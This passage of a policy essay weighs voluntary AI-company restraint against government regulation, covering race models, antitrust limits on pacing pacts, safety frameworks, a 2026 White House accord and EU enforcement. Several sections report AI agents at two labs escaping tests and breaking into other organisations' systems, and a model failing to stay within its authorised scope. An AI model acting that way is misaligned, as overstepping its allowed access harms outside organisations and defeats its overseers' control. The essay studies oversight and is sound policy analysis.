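The model assumes a single finish line and leaves out customers and courts, so its percentages are not forecasts. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may have no finish line, and that companies which enter a market late often do better because they can learn from the leader's research. That would bring the lone racer's payoff closer to 2 than to 5. The race models show that consent fails under certain payoffs, and people who disagree about consent mostly disagree about whether the AI industry has those payoffs.

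### Can customers, insurers and courts do the job?

Sacks's view that customers and lawsuits will restrain providers has considerable merit. A company that causes a disaster also loses its reputation, insurers can refuse to cover a reckless company, and employees who care about the consequences can object or leave. Each of these reduces what a company gains by racing alone. If together they reduce that gain by more than 2, the dilemma disappears.

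Askell and colleagues accept that these incentives exist but think them weaker in AI than in most industries. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model any better than airline passengers can judge aviation software. Waiting to see which models fail is a poor method if a failure may be catastrophic. The companies may also misjudge their own systems. This view dates from 2019, when few people had used a general-purpose model, and may be somewhat out of date. Large firms now buy frontier models and have the staff to test them.

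Better-informed customers would not solve the problem of harm to outsiders. Suppose racing alone carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the provider 15, which is everything it owns. The expected loss is 1.5, so the lone racer's payoff falls from 5 to 3.5, which still exceeds 3. The same accident might cost depositors and other strangers 1,000, but a company that cares only about profit will count only the 15 that a court could collect. Insurance could raise that limit, but Askell and colleagues note that some losses may be too large even for an insurer.

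They also ask why drug companies, which have a lot to gain by being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that in older industries, regulation, self-regulation, liability and markets together make companies bear more of the cost of failures. This is some evidence that market pressure can work, but because it worked alongside the law, the example doesn't show how well it would work alone.

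### Promises made under threat

Even a perfect record of voluntary compliance would not show why the companies complied. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) studied voluntary agreements by industry in European environmental policy and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. The "shadow of hierarchy" is the prospect that the government will step in if the industry does not act.

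If AI pledges work for the same reason, they are partly a product of state power, and they may weaken when the threat of regulation fades. A provider that signed a pledge because it expected a strict law has less reason to keep it once the law looks unlikely to pass.

Threatening a whole industry is also less effective than penalising individual offenders. Suppose, with the original payoffs, that if anyone races, Congress is likely to pass a law that costs both providers 3 on average. A lone racer's payoff falls from 5 to 2, so a provider that trusts its rival should hold back. But if the rival races, the law is likely to pass anyway, so holding back brings −3 and racing brings −2. The threat turns the prisoner's dilemma into the friendlier game, in which holding back is best only if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. A fine that only the racer pays does not depend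 on trust in this way.

Askell and colleagues mention two cases that fit this reasoning. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which observers generally consider more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One possible explanation is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions.

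Threats can also backfire. Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, describes how European transport companies tried to agree on a common loading unit for road, rail and water. In 1997 a technical committee reached a preliminary agreement on designs that would have carried up to 33 pallets, while the comparable international container carried 25. In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognise the designs as official standards and hinted that it might later force or pay companies to use them. Companies found the threat credible, and the process then began to fail. Meyer argues that the threat exposed a technical negotiation to political conflict.

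Meyer's case counts against the general claim that more government pressure produces more self-regulation. AI companies that have begun to agree on safety tests might stop cooperating if they expect officials to turn whatever they agree on into binding law. A shared container design does differ from a promise to delay a product, because Meyer expected every branch of transport to gain from the standard in the long run, while a provider that delays alone loses.

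### When rivals need permission to slow down

Providers could escape the dilemma by agreeing to hold back together, but antitrust law may forbid this. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that agreements among laboratories to slow development could count as agreements between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which raise significant problems under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. According to the law firm, existing exceptions, such as the one for joint research, give only partial protection.

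The payoff table helps explain why antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Two shops that could both charge high prices, but keep undercutting each other, face the same dilemma as the two providers. Antitrust law deliberately keeps companies in that position because it means lower prices for customers. Like price-fixing, a pact to slow AI can raise the companies' payoffs. Whether the pact is a safety measure or a cartel depends on how it affects people whose payoffs aren't in the table.

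Four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after the biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that a slowdown by agreement reduces the value of paid subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, only to a "shortcut" that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". To win, they would have to prove that the public statements amounted to an agreement. But the distinction they draw is a problem for relying on providers' consent, because a provider is legally free to hold back alone, when it has most to lose by doing so, and may be punished for first making sure that its rivals will do the same.

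Amodei anticipated this, and Huamani reports that he wanted the government to mediate talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver, while Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that the companies could work together on safety without one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also saw no need to wait for an exemption. However, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

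American antitrust officials, past and present, have mostly been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He means that big companies could use the combination to keep smaller ones out. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concrete concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the push for an exemption a "ruse".

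These officials are probably right about much of what the companies want to do together. In 2014 the two agencies said companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats, and a warning about a newly found way to misuse a model looks similar. But Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, the capabilities of models or the timing of releases. Those are the agreements that would end a race. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article, reports that they asked for public comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had not replaced the old ones after the comment period closed in May. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors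 whether a coordinated slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

Each provider can take Sacks's advice and slow down alone. If several want a binding agreement on pace, they may need the Justice Department's assurance that it will not prosecute, and even that would not stop customers from suing. Full protection would probably require an act of Congress. A government that can grant this protection can also refuse it or attach conditions, so an agreement among providers might give officials some of the influence that Sacks wants to deny them.

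Refusing permission also has a drawback. The remedies that follow from Armstrong and colleagues' model are fewer teams and closer ties between them. Antitrust law limits both with good reason, because both would concentrate control of AI. Leo XIV deplores both the race and the monopoly in AI, and a pact among the leading companies might end the race by strengthening the monopoly.

### The argument from legitimacy

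Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, has a further complaint. He objects to for-profit companies controlling AI safety through "private self-serving agreements", as Huamani quotes him. Someone could make a similar objection to a pact that was legal, sincere and completely reliable. Its premises are about authority, and none of them requires a broken promise:

1. Providers decide matters that affect nearly everyone and on which reasonable people disagree, such as how much risk of disaster is worth taking and which values a model should follow.
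2. People who make such decisions should answer to those who have to live with the results.
3. Executives answer mainly to their owners and customers, and most of the people affected are neither.
4. A decision to hold back affects everyone just as a decision to go ahead does.

Suppose all the providers agree to delay a model that could break into banks but could also speed up the search for new drugs. They keep their word and no bank loses money, but some patients wait longer for treatment. The companies may have struck the right balance, but the patients and depositors didn't choose the people who made the decision and can't remove them.

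Olah comes close to this argument in the second half of his Vatican speech. He said that computer scientists are not the right people to settle every question about AI, and that the question of what character a model should have is more clearly one for the humanities, religion, philosophy and "society at large". He also said that a laboratory cannot answer how families and communities can flourish alongside AI. But he wanted a wider conversation, and the argument from legitimacy requires more than that, because a company can listen to everybody and still decide alone.

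One objection is that companies make choices for strangers all the time. A carmaker decides how hard its cars brake, and pedestrians don't vote on it. But it decides within limits that a legislature has set and can change, and supporters of the argument want the same for AI. Another objection is that unelected officials would make most of the decisions in any regulatory agency. This is true, so the difference between a company and an agency is one of degree, but officials work under a statute, and voters can replace the politicians who wrote it.

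Polls give the argument some support. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI is developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed is about right and 8 per cent said it is too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September survey of 2,051 adults, who tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own.

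The same public has little confidence in government on AI. About four in ten people in the AP-NORC survey trusted neither party on the issue. In May, two thirds of Americans thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 28 per cent of registered voters wanted the industry itself to oversee AI, while 26 per cent chose state governments, 24 per cent Congress and only 11 per cent the president. The gaps between the first three are too small to show a clear favourite, and the survey predates the incidents and arguments of 2026. Even so, a general wish for restraint does not show which institution the public wants to impose it.

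The argument from legitimacy also does not guarantee that AI will slow down. It gives President Trump a better claim than Amodei to set the pace, because Trump answers to voters, and Trump opposes a slowdown. In the AP-NORC survey, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but they could not vote on that issue alone. Someone who cares only about legitimacy would have to accept his choice until Congress or the voters change it. A private pact might be preferable for those concerned only with effectiveness, if the companies could make one and keep to it.

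## What voluntary restraint has achieved

Sacks's advice that the laboratories slow down without waiting for Washington depends on their ability to restrain themselves. They have been promising governments since 2023 that they will do so, and researchers have checked some of these promises.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The commitments included having people attack their models to find dangerous flaws, sharing what they learned about risks, protecting the models' parameters from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. AP's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) pointed out that some of the commitments called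 for outside oversight without naming anyone to audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 signatories had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest, with 13.

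The companies did worst at protecting their models' parameters, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent for this average, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Every company reported its models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since describing what a model can do also advertises it. The best average, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that made no such models passed automatically.

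A zero in this study means only that there was no public evidence, so the company may have kept its promise in private. The companies had never agreed to publish proof, except on public reporting, and they have good reasons to keep details of their security from thieves. Other scores were generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

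The effect of the commitments is harder to determine. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September about 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores partly reflect things that OpenAI or Google would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues have stronger grounds for criticising the design, because the White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did. The commitments outlasted the Biden administration, even though President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

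### Safety frameworks and the pledge to pause

The next round of promises was more demanding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which explain what dangers a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. They also promised to define the levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below those levels.

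Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52 per cent. One of the most common gaps was that companies did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, although the promise made in Seoul depends on such a threshold.

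The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against superintelligence, gave no company a grade above C+ in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. The grades rely heavily on what companies publish, but a company may test its models more carefully than a thin safety framework suggests, or fail to follow a thorough one.

Anthropic has had such a policy the longest. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and undertook to test for dangerous capabilities at least once for every 400 per cent increase in the computing resources behind its models. Wasil (2023) predicted in *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI* that companies would break such policies under competition. He gave the example of a company that needs two years to learn how to control its new system but has a rival two months behind, and would therefore feel pressure to carry on regardless.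 He also noted that Anthropic had itself allowed for an exception if an irresponsible competitor threatened to get ahead.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had similarly revised its own framework in April 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

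Wasil's prediction was roughly right, though Anthropic changed the promise openly before it had to break it. Under the new wording, the company does not have to pause in a close race, when it would lose the most by pausing. In terms of the payoff example, Anthropic has announced that it will not hold back alone. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it did not prevent the change because it lets providers decide what their frameworks contain.

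A voluntary promise is harder to withdraw when a law backs it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional, but companies can sign it to show that they meet the binding duties in the AI Act. In *The Week in AI Governance*, the blogger thezvi lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the companies that agreed to sign. Musk's AI company, xAI, accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused the code, though it must still comply with the act. Thezvi thinks the code considerably strengthens the companies' earlier commitments because it adds a way to enforce them.

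### Models and training runs that providers held back

In 2026 several providers went beyond publishing policies and gave up something of value. Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at attacking computer systems. It also shared the model quickly with the US government, according to The Strategist, a commentary site run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. A later government order only set the expectation that other companies would do the same. In The Strategist's assessment, this may be enough for models like Mythos but probably not for later ones, which may be good at making biological weapons.

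OpenAI similarly restricted access to GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it rated the model "Critical", the highest category of cyber risk in its own framework, and two days later it began the release. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. In both cases the provider restricted who could use a dangerous model it had already built. OpenAI could still sell Astra's other capabilities, so this kind of restraint costs much less than not building the model.

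A provider gives up more when it stops training. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

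OpenAI went further in late September. AP's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reports that it stopped training its newest models and would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. The pause also covered testing and other use of its most capable models with access to software tools. A few days later, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, which cited The Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

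These decisions are evidence for Sacks's side. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it could have sold, though no law required it to. Mark Zuckerberg makes much the same point about Meta in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), where he cites its delay and implies that the industry does not need to slow down together.

But the restraint came late. The August pauses followed intrusions, some dating back to April, by both companies' AI agents into other organisations' computer systems. Outsiders also relied heavily on the companies for information about what had happened. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at LawAI, concluded that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". He asked for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more insight into the models companies use internally.

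Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI's condition for resuming in September was its own confidence, and nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule it. That may be fine when the company's judgement is good, but the same judgement had produced the systems it then had to pause.

It is also unclear how voluntary the pauses were. The FRONTIER Act had been before the House since 23 July, so OpenAI and Anthropic had a reason to show Congress that they could stop by themselves. The timing fits Héritier and Eckert's account of self-regulation under the threat of legislation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that engineers saw something alarming and reacted.

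In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, yet in August it paused some of its work anyway. This is only one case, but it suggests that a provider's written promises don't reliably predict what it will do, and that it may sometimes show more restraint than it promised.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, a day after news broke that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems that surpass human beings.

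The signatories agreed to four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It is also to try to prevent its models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

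Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names several executives who attended the White House meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, two companies that had made the 2023 commitments.

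A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". He also suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei told reporters the same day that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion". A company might face a claim under ordinary consumer-protection law if it falsely told its customers it was complying, but one that openly withdrew would probably face only bad publicity. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

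The follow-up has been slow. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the administration's task force adopted its charter on 15 October, with 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That gives it until about mid-February 2027. At its first meeting, the task force decided to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks was co-chairing in May. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

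The task force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for the next steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Nine weeks after the signing, the companies were still agreeing when to form the teams and hire the auditors, so it is too early to judge the audits.

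Wang and colleagues advised that commitments should be precise, suit each company's business and allow public verification. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by giving an outside auditor a definite job and, since December, a deadline. But it is imprecise, because monitoring "the alignment of models around critical areas" could mean almost anything until there are standards, which the companies will write themselves. Its terms also aren't tailored to each company's business, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, accepted the same four layers as OpenAI.

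Public verification is the weakest part. Each company hires its own auditor, the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the findings to be published, though the companies may choose to publish them. The government has not set much of an example of openness. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government met the leading laboratories in early August to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models, but kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller laboratories.

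### What the companies ask of government

Amodei had asked for more than the accord contains. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists the three steps he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

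An embedded evaluator could be more useful than an auditor who visits once a year, because someone working inside a laboratory can see a problem before the company has decided how to respond. But the evaluator can stay only as long as the company allows it, so this step is as voluntary as the accord.

The other two steps need governments, because the antitrust question is unsettled and no company can bind a foreign one. In the September essay, Amodei's main request to the state on coordination was to make a voluntary slowdown possible. He moved towards binding rules in the second part, in November.

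OpenAI wants the state involved for a different reason. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and secure computing facilities that no private company can replicate. Voluntary restraint is therefore limited even when a provider sincerely wants to hold back a dangerous model, because the provider may not know enough about, say, foreign weapons programmes to recognise which model is dangerous. The company also treats the earlier voluntary commitments as building blocks for a federal framework, and in September it called for mandatory national rules.

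Companies that ask for binding rules seem to be conceding that they do not expect promises to hold across their industry. Another explanation is Ferguson's suspicion that they are "moat-digging", or using rules to keep out competitors. Both could be true, because a rule can protect the public from a reckless competitor and also protect Anthropic from a cheaper one.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

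Two older industries have tried to regulate themselves after disasters, for long enough that researchers could measure the results.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joseph Rees's book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that a serious accident at the worst plant could finish the industry for all of them. The institute's teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives see how their plants compare when they meet, and poor performance can raise a plant's insurance costs. Unplanned emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, though this wasn't all due to the institute, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory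 Commission also tightened its rules after the accident.

The chemical industry's main American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme's principles and codes of practice. In the early years, members reported on their own progress, and the association had no explicit sanctions for those that fell behind.

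King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. After adjusting for plant size and type of business, they found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the effort to others.

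But a later study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its workers, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Voluntary schemes may therefore work reasonably well when a failure would harm the company itself, but badly when it would mostly harm other people.

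| | Nuclear operators' institute | Responsible Care in its early years | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the members? | Teams that include staff from other operators | The members themselves | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires |
| Who learns the result? | The other operators' chief executives | The trade association, from members' own reports | A committee of the company's board |
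| What happens to a member that ignores criticism? | Pressure from its peers, higher insurance costs, possible action by the federal regulator | Little | Nothing specified |
| Measured results | Far fewer emergency shutdowns | Slower cuts in toxic emissions, but fewer accidents | None yet |

The accord has an outside check, which Responsible Care lacked at first, but otherwise it looks more like that chemical programme than the nuclear one. Copying the nuclear institute's design would help only partly, because some of the reasons the institute succeeded lay in the electricity business.

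The most important of these was probably that nuclear operators hardly competed. In the 1980s most of them sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so an engineer who helped a neighbouring company run its reactor better took no customers from his own. AI providers, by contrast, sell to the same customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn commercial secrets, so Anthropic would have good reason to keep him out. Outside evaluators avoid this problem but have less experience running a frontier laboratory.

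The fear of a shared disaster partly carries over to AI. If one provider's agent caused a catastrophe, the public and Congress would be unlikely to spare the others. But chemical companies also shared a reputation after Bhopal, and this did not make Responsible Care's members cut emissions faster than their competitors. A common interest in avoiding scandal seems to restrain companies only if there is some way to tell which of them is putting the rest at risk.

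AI companies are badly placed to do that. Reactor inspectors had years of operating experience, and the technology they inspected was fairly stable. Wasil complained in 2023 that comparable tests for dangerous AI did not exist. Providers have developed many since, but the accord still prescribes no common method. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, told AP in December that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they behave as they do. Experience of auditing last year's model may therefore be of little help in auditing the next one.

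Peer pressure needed the regulator's backing at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Rees describes how the institute criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board to deal with the management, and the company's top executives left. The FRONTIER Act would give AI auditors a similar connection to the state through emergency referrals to the Secretary of Commerce.

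## Whether governments can constrain AI effectively

The patchy record of voluntary restraint does not by itself justify a law. Intervention would also have to do better, even after counting its own failures and drawbacks. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized opponents of markets for comparing a real market with an ideal government, which he called the "nirvana" approach. Critics of government can make the same mistake in reverse. A regulator that misses half of all dangerous releases falls far short of a perfect one, but it may still prevent more harm than the companies' promises do.

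For a law to help with the bank-hacking model, officials have to find out what the model can do and be willing to act against its maker. They also have to reach everyone else who has a similar model, and stick to their policy when it becomes inconvenient. Critics of regulation doubt that officials will meet any of these conditions.

### What regulators know

A provider's engineers built the model and can test it for as long as they like. Officials depend on what those engineers tell them unless the government has its own experts and its own access to the model.

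The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, order safety measures, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico. It can also interview a company's staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports. An engineer could use that channel to tell officials what the company has left out.

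The office has few people to use these powers. The unit that supervises the most capable models has 37 officials according to tportal, or 36 according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the job will probably require more than 150 people, and that EU salaries cannot compete with those at AI companies. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience of AI safety.

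Britain's AI Security Institute has more expertise but no power to compel anyone. The institute, a research body within a government department, had more than a hundred technical staff by 2025. Providers voluntarily let it test their models. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, but neither government could have required this.

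The American body lacks the powers of the European one and the money of the British one. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Even the smallest provider that the FRONTIER Act would cover spends more than thirty times as much on AI as CAISSI gets. CAISSI's director lost his job within days of his appointment in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move might give the centre more influence or make its findings easier to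 suppress.

CAISSI also relies on the industry for some of its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with CAISSI, and 49 per cent of Scale was bought in 2025 by Meta, whose models such tests are meant to check. Meta's stake doesn't make the test a bad one, and Scale did report a result unfavourable to the industry. It found that models usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dangerous.

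Regulators and AI providers share some gaps in knowledge that even unlimited funding for regulators would not close. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that there is no standard way to test whether an agent acts safely, even when it books a flight. Checking that the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

Regulators' lack of knowledge is therefore a stronger objection to today's agencies than to regulation itself. A legislature can grant agencies access by law and pay for more staff. It can also require providers to prove that their systems are safe, so that officials have to judge a safety case rather than build one. Officials still need the expertise to spot what a safety case leaves out, and people with that expertise can earn far more at the companies being regulated.

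### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests dealt with safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

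The harder case is the AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic during the summer and hacked other organisations. The Commission wrote to both companies in October, and KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that it had received their replies by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said in early December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. At that point the Commission had fined neither company and was officially still assessing their replies.

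The AI Act may not cover these incidents. Some lawyers say that it applies only to models already on the market, and the agents were still in testing. A Commission official responded, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the rules do not apply during a test but begin to apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the law would apply to a dangerous experiment only after it had gone wrong. But KultureGeek points out that Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development, which would support earlier action.

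The fines may also be too small. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a large provider, the maximum is about eleven days' revenue. Suppose delaying a model for a month would cost the provider a tenth of that month's sales, or three days' revenue. Even the maximum fine would then deter an early release only if the provider thought it had more than a roughly 27 per cent chance of paying it. Exclusion from the European market would hurt the provider much more, but a regulator is less likely to impose it because European customers would lose the model too.

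US pressure makes either penalty riskier for the EU to use. In July, the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, which would leave the EU another month or two to set it.

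The Commission has moved faster where the law is more specific. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. The same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Officials can recognise a forbidden image on sight, but they have to judge whether a provider assessed a risk well enough, and the provider usually knows more about that risk than they do.

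### Capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". The state can do things for companies that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping new competitors out. A rule like that may be worth millions to each of a few companies and cost each customer only a few dollars, so the companies hire lobbyists while the customers never find out about the rule. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where railways carried freight over distances short enough for trucks to compete.

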